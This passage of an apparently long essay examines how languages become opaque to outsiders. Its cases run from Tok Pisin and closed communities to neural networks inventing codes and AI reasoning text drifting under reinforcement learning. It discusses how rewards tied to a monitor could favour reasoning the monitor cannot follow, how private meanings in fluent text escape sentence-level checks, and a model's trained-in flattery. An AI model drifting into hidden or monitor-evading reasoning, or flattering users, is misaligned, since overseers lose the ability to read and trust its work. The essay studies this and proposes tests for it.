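| baimbai mi go | by and by me go | I will go |

The grammar is regular too. A learner of English has to memorize "go", "goes", "went" and "gone", but the Tok Pisin verb "go" keeps one form, and a separate word such as "baimbai" shows when the action happens.

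These phrases may puzzle an English speaker at first, but they are easy to learn. Someone who knows "gras", "bilong" and "maus" can work out the word for a moustache without being told. The stockbroker's telegraph code word "REVERE" was short, but nobody could work out what it meant. A pidgin therefore has limited resources without being a private code, but this transparency requires three words where English has one.

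Daily use then shortens the forms. "Baimbai" became "bai", which in fast speech is only a weak syllable near the verb. Gillian Sankoff and Suzanne Laberge studied this in the early 1970s, when many children in the towns were growing up with Tok Pisin as their first language. The children spoke faster than their parents and ran more words together. But the adults, who had learned it as a second language, had already mostly replaced "baimbai" with "bai". So frequent use had started the change, and the children only took it further. Phrases also shrank into compounds. "Gras bilong maus" became "mausgras", much as "the rate at which cracks grow" becomes "crack growth rate" in a scientific article.

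"Bai" saves a syllable each time it is used, but an English speaker can no longer recognize "by and by" in it and has to learn it as a new word.

### Talking only to insiders

Several linguists think that a language people use only among themselves becomes harder for outsiders over time. William Thurston, who worked on New Britain in Papua New Guinea in the 1980s, argued that this happens as the language gains irregular forms, idioms and clipped pronunciations. He called the process esoterogeny, and linguists call the language of such a closed community esoteric.

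Alison Wray and George Grace gave a fuller account of the mechanism in 2007. People in a closed community know the same places, relatives and events, so they can leave a lot unsaid. If everyone in a village knows that one man spends his mornings in a garden on the hill, "he's up" is enough to tell them where he is. A stranger needs a sentence built from familiar parts by general rules. Wray and Grace also argue that people analyze an expression only as far as they need to. A child can pick up "he's up" whole, irregularities included, while an adult newcomer looks for rules and tends to apply them everywhere.

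Peter Trudgill added in 2011 that the kind of contact matters. Adults tend to simplify a language when many of them learn it, but when children grow up with two languages over many generations, they may make one more complex by carrying over features from the other. His examples of isolation include Faroese, which has kept case endings mostly lost in Norwegian, a language with a long history of contact with German-speaking merchants.

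On these accounts, isolation mainly lets odd forms persist, because nobody is around who would have trouble understanding them. The forms themselves have other causes, such as shortening through frequent use, chance, or a wish to sound different from the next village. A reward that depends only on correct answers likewise lets odd forms persist in a model's reasoning text, and a length penalty could cause some of the shortening.

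### Do real languages fit?

In 2010, Gary Lupyan and Rick Dale compared the grammars of more than 2,000 languages with the size of their populations. Languages with more speakers tended to have simpler systems of prefixes and endings, and to use separate words instead, as English does with "will" for the future. They attributed this to adult learners, who find endings hard. They had no good count of adult learners for most languages, so they used the number of speakers as a proxy.

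But languages are not independent cases. Suppose one ancient language lost its case endings and then split into 20 languages that all have large populations today. A simple count would give 20 pieces of evidence that large populations lose endings, even though the loss happened only once. Neighboring languages also borrow from each other. Lupyan and Dale partly accounted for this, but Olena Shcherbakova and colleagues used stricter methods in 2023, with a newer database of about 1,300 languages. They modeled both ancestry and geography, and tested the number of native speakers, the share of non-native speakers, the number of neighboring languages and official status. None of these was associated with simpler grammar. The few associations they found were weak and were with more complex grammar.

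That seriously weakens the claim about endings, but it does less damage to the claim about opacity. Shcherbakova and colleagues measured how much a grammar packs into prefixes and endings, and how many distinctions it forces speakers to make. A language can have many endings that are all regular, or few endings and hundreds of idioms. Thurston, Wray and Grace cared at least as much about irregular forms and what speakers leave unsaid, and nobody has measured those across a thousand languages.

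Experiments can isolate community size, which the surveys can't. In 2019, Limor Raviv, Antje Meyer and Shiri Lev-Ari had groups of four and groups of eight invent languages. Participants typed made-up words to describe shapes moving across a screen, a partner tried to identify the scene, and then everyone changed partners. The groups of eight developed more systematic languages, and did so faster. For example, one part of a word might describe the shape and another the direction. The groups of four differed much more from one another, and some of their languages stayed fairly unsystematic.

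None of the participants was a newcomer, so the difference came from the number of partners alone. In a group of four, each person can remember which of three partners says "wopu" for a certain scene. In a group of eight, each person has seven partners who all start with their own words, so remembering who says what becomes too hard and a pattern that everyone can follow helps more. Systematic languages also help people who have never met. Galke and Raviv describe a later experiment in which people who had learned such a language separately tended to make up the same labels for things they had not seen before.

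The small groups are the better comparison for a single model. Their results differ from group to group and are not always opaque. Separate training runs also diverged for two of the three models that Sullivan and Koller tested.

### What a new learner does to a language

A language also changes as new people learn it. A learner hears only part of what speakers could say and remembers only part of that, a limit linguists call the learning bottleneck. A form that fits a pattern can survive because the learner can reconstruct it, but an arbitrary form survives only if the learner hears and remembers it.

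Simon Kirby and colleagues separated learning from communication in experiments and simulations that they published in 2015. Participants learned made-up names for 12 objects, which combined three shapes with four surface patterns, and then used the names with a partner. In some groups, a new pair learned the names from the previous pair's output, and so on down a chain. In others, the same two people simply carried on. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory had people learn and pass on a language without using it to communicate. Here are invented examples of what each arrangement tends to produce:

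| Arrangement | Striped star | Dotted star | Striped ring | Dotted ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New learners, no communication | bo | bo | bo | bo |
| Same pair throughout | kimu | pato | lige | sune |
| New learners who also communicate | kimu | kita | lomu | lota |

The first language is very easy to learn but useless for telling objects apart. The second works well for the two people who know it. Only the third has a pattern, in which "ki" means stars, "lo" means rings, "mu" means stripes and "ta" means dots.

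For 12 objects, the patterned language has seven parts to learn (three shapes and four surfaces), and the arbitrary one has 12 names. With ten shapes and ten surfaces, the numbers are 20 and 100. So the advantage of a pattern grows with the number of things people talk about, and it is larger when learners have poorer memories. If each learner in a chain has an 80 percent chance of retaining an arbitrary name, the name has about a 33 percent chance of surviving five learners. If each has a 99 percent chance, the name's chance of surviving is about 95 percent.

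Names that people use often are easier to retain. In 2007, Erez Lieberman and colleagues traced 177 verbs that were irregular in Old English and found that 98 were still irregular. Speakers regularized "holp", the old past tense of "help", to "helped", while "went" and "was" survived because every child hears them constantly. The team estimated that a verb people use 100 times less often than another becomes regular ten times as fast.

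Kirby's closed pairs kept using names much like those they had started with. These names were arbitrary because the experimenters had supplied arbitrary ones. A model starts reinforcement learning with ordinary English, so by analogy, isolation alone should leave it writing ordinary English, and any move away from that would need another cause.

### Change that serves identity or secrecy

Some changes people make to their languages have nothing to do with saving effort. On the island of Bougainville, speakers of one dialect of Buin use masculine agreement where other dialects use feminine, and vice versa. This swap saves no sounds. The linguist Don Laycock thought that a speaker had probably started it to make the village's speech distinct.

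In 1976 Halliday, the linguist who traced the article about glass, described a more extreme case that he called an anti-language. Thieves, prisoners and others at odds with society build their own vocabulary on top of the ordinary grammar. They do this partly for secrecy, but Halliday thought the language's role in sustaining a separate society with its own values mattered more. A study he drew on recorded 41 words for the police and 21 for a bomb in the criminal slang of Calcutta, although speakers who only wanted to save effort would need one short word for each.

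Gareth Roberts tested the role of identity in an experiment published in 2010. Players on competing teams all learned the same small artificial language, then exchanged resources anonymously by typing in it. In some games, players did better if they were generous to teammates but not to opponents, and they could tell the two apart only by how they wrote. The teams' versions of the language diverged only when players had this reason to recognize teammates and also met them often.

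Ordinary training on answers gives a model neither motive, although the model can still copy slang that people invented for such reasons. But a developer could unintentionally reward secrecy. If the reward falls whenever a monitor flags something in the reasoning text, then text the monitor can't follow will get a higher reward than plain text with the same content.

Terms coined for efficiency should be used differently from terms coined for secrecy. A model that coins terms to save tokens needs only one for each thing and has good reason to keep using it. Criminals have to replace their words when the police learn them, and using several words for one thing also makes their speech harder for anyone listening in to follow. A model that kept changing its name for the same file without saving tokens would therefore be more worrying than one that always used the same odd name.

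### How closed is a single model?

A model that writes reasoning text and then reads it resembles a closed community with a single member. It has no newcomers who must learn its habits and no partners who use language differently. The 16 attempts R1-Zero made at each question don't change this, because they all came from the same weights. Galke and Raviv note that even in simulated populations, larger groups of agents develop more systematic codes only under further conditions, such as differences between the agents.

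The comparison with two people who have talked for years overstates the danger in one important way. They remember their earlier conversations, but a model loses its notes when it starts the next problem. A private habit therefore lasts only if reinforcement learning puts it into the weights, which happens slowly and only if the habit occurs often in successful attempts.

The comparison with closed human communities also understates how far machine text could drift from what people can understand. Insiders in those communities have the same memory limits as outsiders. Clark and colleagues point out that people remember the distant parts of a text badly, and that sentences which regularly fail to get a message across tend to drop out of a language. Models, however, can consult everything in a very long text. Research cited in the paper found that larger models often predict human reading times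 less well than smaller ones do, and that artificially limiting a model's memory brings its behavior closer to people's. So the memory limits that have kept human sentences understandable to people don't apply when the only reader is a model.

### Writing for other models

An Anthropic engineer's explanation of Claude's dense style fits this pattern. Jackson Kernion, who works on fine-tuning Claude, said in September 2026 that development after Claude Opus 4.6 focused more on math and code, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* ("Anthropic engineer explains why Claude's writing got worse"; IT之家, 2026). By his account, the models also got a lot of training in writing technical explanations for other AI models, so they learned to write for those readers instead of for people.

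Kernion compared the outcome to autistic people who talk only with each other and develop a way of speaking that works well for them but is hard for outsiders to follow. He added that language models have a much larger working memory than people and notice subtler cues, so text that suits them seems overloaded to human readers. He attributed the problem to the balance between rewards for text that models understand well and rewards for text that people understand, and said that more training on math and code requires more of the second kind to compensate. He thought that Opus 5.5 had a better balance, though he did not say it wrote better than Opus 4.6.

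This is secondhand testimony without figures, but it comes from someone in a position to know. Clark and colleagues' measurements agree with part of it, since Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult constructions than Opus 5. They also make a similar guess about the cause, which is that training on human ratings rewarded models for being understood, while training on checkable answers removes people from the process and may let models develop a dialect that is useful to them. Because earlier work had found that human ratings favor long responses, they think pressure toward compression more plausibly comes from the checkable answers.

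Kernion's account requires only a reader who doesn't mind density, so the style could develop even without a length penalty. A developer could test this account against the explanation that a length penalty causes the compression by rewarding one model for explanations that another model understands, without penalizing length, and checking whether stacked nouns and dropped words still increase.

Writing for other models is also less closed than writing for oneself. The reader doesn't have the writer's earlier steps, so the text must explain which test "the restart test" refers to, but it can use technical terms from many fields without explanation. Such text therefore tends to contain many public technical terms and few private coinages, which is roughly how people describe Claudish. Reasoning text has no outside reader, so if Kernion is right about the replies, the reasoning text might well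 be more private than they are.

### When the next model learns from the last

Developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote. The new model is then a fresh learner, like those in Kirby's chains, and one might hope that the bottleneck would make the language more regular.

A 2025 study by Tom Kouwenhoven, Max Peeperkorn and Tessa Verhoef gives some reason for that hope. They had language models learn small artificial languages, use them with each other and pass them on. The languages became easier to learn and gained some structure. But they sometimes degenerated until one word stood for many different things, as also happens when people pass on a language without having to communicate in it.

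But a large model is an unusual learner because it can memorize. A human apprentice who heard "trug" a few times might forget it and say "minus", while a model that sees it in thousands of fine-tuning examples will learn to write it. The model is therefore much closer to the learner in the earlier calculation who retains 99 percent of arbitrary names than to the one who retains 80 percent.

The sample of text a model gets limits what it can learn. If an expression turns up in one of every 10,000 reasoning texts and developers train the successor on 10,000 of them, there is a 37 percent chance that none contains it. An expression found in one of every 100 texts will turn up in about 100 of them. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) saw the general effect when they repeatedly trained a small language model on its predecessor's output. Uncommon material disappeared first, and the text later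 became repetitive, although keeping a tenth of the original human data largely prevented the damage. A model's successors should therefore keep common oddities and lose rare ones, somewhat as English speakers have done with irregular verbs.

Removing the oddities from the examples may not be enough. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, removed anything suspicious, and trained a second copy of the same underlying model on the lists. The copy began to prefer owls too, but the preference did not transfer between models with different origins. The experiment shows that a model can learn things from a closely related model's text that a person cannot see in it, though it tested preferences, and private vocabulary may behave differently.

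Evidence from released models is anecdotal. The blog post *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* (cmart, 2026) gives the impression, without counts, that models trained even slightly on Claude's output, such as Kimi K3, sound like Claude, while GPT-5 and Gemma 4 write more normally. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) reports a count by one user, who found "load-bearing" 0.5 times per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 times in Opus 4.7. Users were still complaining about the word in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The later models may have inherited it from Opus 4.7's text, or the same kind of training may have produced it again each time, and the complaints don't show which.

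Jadhav's other example had a different outcome. In 2025, users objected that Claude kept saying "You're absolutely right!", even in response to "Yes please". Anthropic then released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said that it had trained the model to flatter less, and by the new year users were complaining about other phrases instead. Jadhav can't prove that the release caused this change, but the example shows how slowly readers affect a model's language. A user can complain or write an instruction, which Jadhav says the model tends to ignore, but otherwise has to wait for the next model. Users can't complain about reasoning text they never see.

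### Teams of agents

Developers increasingly have several copies of a model work on one task and send each other messages. Such a team could develop its own dialect, and models can certainly take the first step, which is to agree on names. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) put language models in groups of 24 or more and paired them at random. In each round, both members of a pair chose a name from a list and scored if their choices matched. The groups settled on a common name even though no model could see what the whole group was doing. A minority that kept using a different name could later switch the whole group to it if the minority was large enough.

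Agreeing on a name from a list is far from building a dialect. The models didn't coin anything, and they faced no penalty for length. Their weights didn't change either, so the convention existed only in the record of recent rounds and would have been lost without it. A lasting team dialect would probably need reinforcement learning on the team's joint success.

The closest human cases suggest what to expect from each arrangement:

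| Arrangement | Closest human case | Expected text |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on its own reasoning | The pair that never changes | English at first, with changes that save tokens or arise by chance and that nobody corrects; separate runs diverge |
| Fixed team trained together | A small closed village | Terms the team shares and outside models miss |
| Team with changing members | A large town, or traders in port | Longer messages, regular patterns and public words |
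| Model trained to explain things to other models | A profession writing for its members | Very dense text, but mostly in public terms |
| Successor trained on its predecessor's texts | A child with an excellent memory | Common oddities survive and rare ones disappear |

The cleanest test would compare stable pairs of models with pairs whose members change. Researchers could train pairs to solve problems together under a length penalty. In half of the pairs, they would replace one partner from time to time with a copy of the original model, which writes ordinary English and has not learned the pair's habits. Messages from the pairs with replacements should be somewhat longer and easier for an outside reader to follow. If replacements are too rare, the pair will have time to develop a code, and the newcomer, with its large memory, may simply learn it.

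## Codes that neural networks invent under reward

Researchers can change what neural networks gain from communicating and then rerun the development of their language, which is impossible with human languages. In a typical experiment, two small networks start with no language and have to invent a code to earn a reward.

### The signaling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic game in 1969. A sender sees an object and emits symbols that have no meaning yet. A receiver sees only the symbols and picks an object. If the receiver picks the object the sender saw, both earn a reward, and training makes the choices that led to the reward more likely.

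Here are four invented codes for four objects:

| Object | Patterned | Arbitrary | Shuffled English | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | aa | ab | "blue square" | aa |
| Red square | ab | ba | "red circle" | ab |
| Blue circle | ba | bb | "red square" | aa |
| Blue square | bb | aa | "blue circle" | bb |
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Any code that gives each object its own name earns the full reward. The ambiguous code loses a quarter of it because the receiver has to guess between the two circles. The reward doesn't depend on how well an outsider can understand the code. An outsider who knows three names in the patterned code can work out the fourth, while an outsider who reads the shuffled English will misunderstand it without noticing.

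There are 24 ways to assign these four two-letter names to the objects, and 8 of them are patterned. The proportion falls quickly as the number of objects grows. Suppose there are 64 three-symbol names for 64 objects that differ in three features, each with four values. The number of codes that earn full reward has 90 digits, and only 82,944 of those codes use one symbol for each feature. If training were equally likely to produce any successful code, it would almost never produce a patterned one.

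### Restricting vocabulary and memory

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, used 64 objects of this kind, such as a purple dotted square. One network saw the object. The other had to find out two of its features, for example color and shape, by asking two questions of one symbol each. The researchers trained the networks on 80 percent of the objects and tested them on the rest:

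| Symbols available | Answerer remembers round 1 | What the networks did | Both features right for new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 for questions, 64 for answers | Yes | Mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols | 25.6% |
| 3 for questions, 12 for answers | Yes | Changed an answer's meaning between rounds | Somewhat higher |
| 3 for questions, 4 for answers | No | Used one question per feature and one answer per value | 74.4% |

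The networks scored perfectly on the training objects in all three arrangements. The middle one is the most surprising, because the networks had exactly one question for each feature and one answer for each value but didn't use them that way. Instead, the questioner used its first question to indicate which pair of features it needed, and the two answers together identified one of the 16 possible combinations. Twelve symbols allow 144 such pairs of answers, which left ample room for an irregular code.

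Four symbols allow only 16 pairs. Without memory, the answerer also couldn't tell the rounds apart, so a symbol had to mean the same thing in both rounds. A person would still need a key to learn that "1" means "blue" after one question and "triangle" after another, but the key would have 15 entries instead of 64.

A reasoning model is much closer to the first arrangement. It has a huge vocabulary of tokens and can consult everything it has written, so it lacks the restrictions that made these codes regular.

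### Why common messages came out longest

These networks also had no incentive to send short messages. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) gave a sender network 1,000 inputs whose frequencies followed the pattern of word frequencies in human languages. The most common input appeared 13 percent of the time, and the rarest appeared one-thousandth as often. Messages could have up to 30 symbols, from an alphabet of 40.

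By Zipf's law of abbreviation, common inputs should get short messages. Instead, almost all messages ran close to the limit, and the most common inputs got the longest ones. These are the average lengths, weighted by how often each message occurs:

| Code | Symbols per message |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 2.29 |
| Common English words, in letters | 3.68 |
| Networks with a length penalty | 7.22 |
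| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Networks without a penalty | 29.40 |

To find the cause, the researchers examined networks before training. Untrained senders wrote messages about as long as random typing would produce, so they had no bias toward length. But trained senders' long messages put untrained receivers into more distinct internal states than other codes did, which should make the messages easier to tell apart. Length helped the receiver, and the sender faced no penalty for it. People in the experiment by Kanwal and colleagues also preferred long names when there was no penalty for sending them.

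A penalty on length restored Zipf's pattern, but fewer runs then learned to communicate at all. When the penalty was too large, none did.

### A lazy speaker and an impatient listener

In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) replaced one symbol at a time in the long messages with a random one and checked whether the receiver's guess changed. Only about 11 percent of the symbols, roughly three per message, made any difference, and these came at the very end. When they counted only those symbols, common inputs did have shorter messages, so the networks had developed a compact code but put symbols that carried no information in front of it.

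The researchers then changed both networks. They made the speaker "lazy" by adding a length penalty that grows with accuracy:

penalty per symbol = accuracy⁴⁵ ÷ 10

The weight of the penalty on message length is about 0.0009 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.064 at 99 percent, so the networks can explore long messages first and have to shorten them only once they communicate well. The "impatient" listener guesses after every symbol and is trained on the average of all its guesses. In a ten-symbol message, nine guesses can be right if the content arrives with the second symbol, but only one can if it arrives with the tenth.

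| Networks | Where the content is | Average length, all inputs equal | Common inputs get shorter messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | End | 29.6 | No |
| Lazy speaker only | End | Near 30 | No |
| Impatient listener only | Beginning | About 20 | Yes |
| Both | Beginning | 5.5 | Yes |

With both changes, the average message length was almost the same as the average word length in four human languages. Impatience alone moved the content to the front but did not penalize the speaker for continuing afterward. The content was at the end when the speaker was only lazy, so cutting a message short removed it. Accuracy then fell, and the length penalty nearly vanished.

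So the need for both changes depends partly on using a penalty that weakens when accuracy falls. The fixed penalty used by Chaabouni and colleagues shortened messages without an impatient listener, though not as far. A penalty on reasoning text that applies only to correct answers also weakens when accuracy falls. A developer could imitate an impatient listener by stopping a model at random points and rewarding it if it can already answer. That should discourage padding at the start, although the model can't answer a hard problem before it has done the work.

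### The negotiating agents

Reasoning models start with human language, so experiments with agents that do the same are more relevant. Researchers call it "language drift" when training moves such an agent's language away from ordinary human use. According to the review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), this happens when researchers combine supervised training on language with reinforcement learning. Developers of reasoning models also combine the two.

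The best-known case comes from *Deal or No Deal?*, a 2017 paper by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook. Two agents had to divide books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each agent. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Reinforcement learning then rewarded one agent for the value of the items it obtained.

That agent practiced against a partner whose weights stayed fixed because, as the paper explains in one sentence, updating both agents had led them to diverge from human language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) prints some of the resulting dialogue. One agent's message begins "balls have zero to me to me to me" and continues in the same way for 20 words.

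The researchers had changed the experiment, although many news outlets reported that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm. BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* traces how the story grew and quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Facebook's *Deal or no deal*, published before those reports, explained that the team kept the partner fixed and continued training on humanlike text to prevent a private language.

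Batra thought such repetition could carry meaning. In Dazed's *Facebook kills bots after they create their own language*, he suggests that saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item, and compares this to human shorthand. But Lewis and colleagues published no measurements of the agents that drifted, so there is no evidence that the number of repetitions mattered or that the agents bargained better this way than in English. The message is also longer than "I don't want any balls". Researchers could have tested Batra's idea by removing some repetitions and checking whether the partner's reply changed, as Rita and colleagues later did with single symbols.

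The published agents, trained with the fixed partner, changed their language only slightly. The model's perplexity on human messages, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, rose from 5.47 before reinforcement learning to 5.86 afterward. Part of that increase may reflect a different bargaining strategy.

Yet an agent can write fluent English and still come to suit its training partner better than it suits people. The reward-trained agent beat the imitation agent by 7.1 points to 4.2, but against people it scored 4.3 to their 5.0. One reason is that some of the reward-trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the simulated partner but led people to walk away.

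### When "punk" means "child"

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured drift directly. One agent translated French captions into English, and another translated the English into German. The first agent's reward depended only on the probability the second agent assigned to the correct German. Both agents had already learned ordinary translation, so the English they shared began as real English.

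The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Agents | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained | 12.38 | 24.51 |

The German score rose by about eight points, while the English score fell by more than half. Training only the second agent raised the German score by six points, so most of the improvement didn't require drift.

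In one run, the first agent used "punk" in 15 of 35 captions where the human translation had "child", and the second agent translated it correctly as "Kind". No training example had linked the two words. The new meaning did not shorten the captions, since "punk" replaced a single word that was just as short.

Another message read "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" several more times. The German version correctly mentioned an older man. Perhaps "teaching" had come to mean "man", or perhaps the second agent guessed, since men are common in captions.

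The English messages also became so long that the researchers had to cap them. The first agent had no incentive to stop and often kept sending the same word. It still used the most frequent English words less often than people do, possibly because they do little to distinguish one caption from another. Missing grammatical words therefore don't prove that a writer is saving effort.

Rewarding the first agent for probable English raised its English score to about 22–25 and improved the German too. But some words still changed meaning, because a sentence that wrongly mentions a punk can still be probable English. The researchers saw no such cases when they also rewarded messages that matched the picture. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), a study of restarting agents to preserve their language, includes a sample with similar damage: "two children dig holes in the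 planplanplan".

### Three kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested whether people could understand such agents. A speaker described one of two similar cartoon scenes and a listener had to pick the one described, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Speaker | Success with the listener it trained with | Success with people |
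|---|---|---|
| Invents a code from nothing | 98% | 50% |
| Learned to write captions, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Learned captions, then trained by reward | 82% | 62% |
| Same, but held near its original probabilities | 79% | 69% |
| Caption writer frozen; reward only picks among its sentences | 83% | 86% |

The networks communicated almost perfectly in the code they invented from nothing, but people could get no information from it. Starting with English helped, but reward training still made the captions less useful to people. The frozen caption writer worked best with people because the reward could change which sentence the speaker chose but not how the sentences were written.

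Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift:

| Drift | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The grammar breaks down | "it is camping camping" |
| Semantic | A word no longer fits what it describes | "tree" for the ground |
| Pragmatic | A true, fluent sentence tells the partner something that people can't see in it | "Mike has a hat", when he has one in both pictures |

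In the last example, the listener still picked the right picture. The two networks had developed a convention that people didn't share. To them, the sentence might have meant that Mike's hat was yellow, or even that one picture was brighter.

To study this separately, the researchers had the speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was good English and true. When reward trained only the choice of caption, the partner network succeeded 88 percent of the time and people succeeded 92 percent of the time. When it also changed how both networks processed the pictures, the partner's success rate rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88 percent.

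This result is the most troubling for readers of reasoning text, because checking each sentence for grammar and truth would not reveal private meaning. The evidence for private meaning is that the trained partner can use the text better than an outsider can. An outsider may also struggle for other reasons, so the size of this gap is only a rough measure.

### More partners and fresh learners

People in larger groups tend to invent more regular languages, but simply adding neural networks to a population does not reliably make their codes more regular. Galke and Raviv suggest this is largely because networks, unlike people, have ample memory for irregular codes.

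In 2022, Mathieu Rita and colleagues gave the agents different learning speeds. This partly recovered the tendency of larger groups to develop more regular codes, especially when senders learned much faster than receivers. In 2023, Paul Michel and colleagues tied each sender to a receiver, so that every agent both produced and understood messages. Larger populations then developed more regular codes.

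Periodically resetting networks to their untrained state is the most reliable known way to make their codes regular. Resetting only some of the agents, or parts of one agent, can be enough. Reset networks favor names that follow a pattern, as new learners did in Kirby's chains of human learners.

In a 2020 study, networks with irregular codes often described new objects as well as networks with regular ones. A later reanalysis attributed this result to the measure of regularity, which counted a code as irregular if it had several forms for one meaning. Galke, Raviv and a colleague then found that small networks and GPT-3, an early large language model, also generalized better from more regular artificial languages. Even large models can therefore benefit from a regular language, but success alone may not lead them to invent one.

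### From two small networks to one large model

The agents in these experiments differ from models that write reasoning text. They send messages to a partner, many start without a language, and their networks are tiny. In the study by Rita and colleagues, for example, each network had a single layer.

In one respect, private meanings develop more easily without a separate partner. A large language model uses the same weights to write text and to read it, so any change to how it writes also changes how it reads. In the caption experiment, the gap between how well the partner network and people understood the captions grew as reward changed more parts of the two networks. Ordinary reinforcement learning on answers can change writing and reading at once, and it involves no outside reader.

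But those shared weights also read the user's question in ordinary English, which should keep many word meanings from changing. In the translation game, the only English the second agent read during joint training came from the first agent, so nothing required it to keep understanding "child" as people do. A reasoning model that lost the usual sense of "child" would fail questions about children. It could still start to write "punk" for "child" in its own reasoning, but it would have to use context to tell that meaning of "punk" from the usual one.

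A code that two networks invent from nothing shows what can develop under a reward, but a model that starts with fluent English is unlikely to end up with such a code. The drift of English-speaking agents is better evidence of how its language might change, though those agents knew far less English than a large model and trained on one narrow task. The word "punk" could change meaning partly because captions rarely need it to describe punks. A large model that trains on many subjects should drift more slowly.

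The finding that common inputs get the longest messages is the one that depends most on the networks' design. The receivers were recurrent networks, which read a message one symbol at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can look back at any token directly, so it may not favor long messages in the same way. There is little reason to expect a reasoning model to use its longest expressions for its most common ideas.

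The more general result about length does hold for large language models. In the picture games of Vaduguru and colleagues, the models shortened their messages when training rewarded both success and brevity, but not when it rewarded success alone. Longer text can also give a reasoning model more computation, so there is even less pressure toward brevity when training doesn't penalize length.

### Predictions for reasoning text

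Without a penalty on length, reinforcement learning on answers should not shorten reasoning text overall. As predicted, R1-Zero's text grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens. Researchers should check for hidden length penalties before counting a case of shortening as evidence against the prediction. For example, if a developer cuts off every attempt at a fixed number of tokens, long attempts lose their reward, which puts pressure on the model to shorten its text.

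Unless a reward for ordinary use or some other constraint keeps the model near its original language, some words should change meaning, even without a length penalty. The new expressions need not be shorter. Words that rarely appear in questions or answers should change first, because training seldom depends on their ordinary meanings. The meanings of "not" and "twelve" should change more slowly.

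Researchers could test whether meanings change during reinforcement learning by saving a copy of the model before it begins. At intervals, they would give the saved copy and the trained model the same reasoning text, without its final answer, and ask them to finish the problem. The trained model may do better only because it has improved at math, so they should repeat the test with a careful plain-English paraphrase of the text. If meanings have changed, the saved copy should trail the trained model by more on the original text than on the paraphrase, and this difference should grow with training. If the difference stays near zero through long training that rewards only answers, the prediction about meanings is wrong.

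## Language drift: change that need not save effort

A new form can spread through a language without being shorter, clearer or more useful than the old one, because speakers copy what they happen to hear. If they hear "snuck" more often than "sneaked" one year, more of them will say "snuck" the next. Reinforcement learning also works from a sample, since it raises the probability of whichever successful attempts a model happens to produce. Chance may therefore explain some of the oddities in reasoning text that save no tokens.

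Geneticists use "drift" for change that comes from chance in copying, and contrast it with selection, where something favors one form over another. Some linguists use the word for almost the opposite, a slow change in one direction. AI researchers use "language drift" for any movement away from ordinary human language, whether chance or something else causes it.

### How far luck can change a language

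Suppose people in a village use a verb's past tense ten times a year, five times in each of two forms, and each use copies a random one from the year before. The split stays even on average, but in a typical year it shifts by one or two uses, or about 16 percentage points. If they use the verb 1,000 times a year, the typical shift is less than 2 points. Once a form drops to zero, nobody can copy it, so chance will eventually replace one form with the other, and much sooner if the verb is rare.

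Selection adds a steady push. In the version of this model used by Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, luck aside,

new odds of a form = old odds × e^s

where s is the strength of selection in each generation. With s = 0.1, a form that starts at 50 percent reaches 88 percent after 20 generations. With s = 0, only luck remains.

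A formula of the same kind described how a length penalty led Clark and colleagues' small model to drop "that". Its exponent was proportional to the number of tokens saved, so the penalty does not favor a choice that saves no tokens. Their runs with neither a penalty nor an anchor ended up with widely different preferences, as expected if chance drove the changes.

Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, showed that when people learn from a sample of speech how often to use each form, the frequencies of the forms drift by chance. This drift alone produces several familiar patterns, including the S-shaped curve of a change that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Linguists had often taken such a curve as a sign that something favored the new form.

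A better test uses each rise and fall in a form's frequency along the way. If only luck is at work, these changes should average out to zero once they are adjusted for how far luck could have moved the form at each point. Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, applied this test to 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, using about 700,000 examples from American texts written between 1810 and 2009. They rejected luck alone as the explanation for only six. "Lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove" were replacing regular forms, while "weaved" and "smelled" were replacing irregular ones. The researchers estimated that about two of the six results may be false alarms.

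For most of the other verbs, including "burnt" and "burned", luck was enough to explain the change. Luck also had more effect on rare verbs, as in the village. In some cases selection was probably present but too weak to matter. Speakers may prefer "knit" to "knitted" because "knit" rhymes with other irregular verbs, but it scored only 1.7 on a scale that compares selection with luck, while "lit" scored 30.5.

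The number of verbs found to be under selection is more reliable than the list of which verbs they are. In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of dividing the two centuries into periods. Most divisions gave between three and seven verbs under selection, but only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" were among them most of the time.

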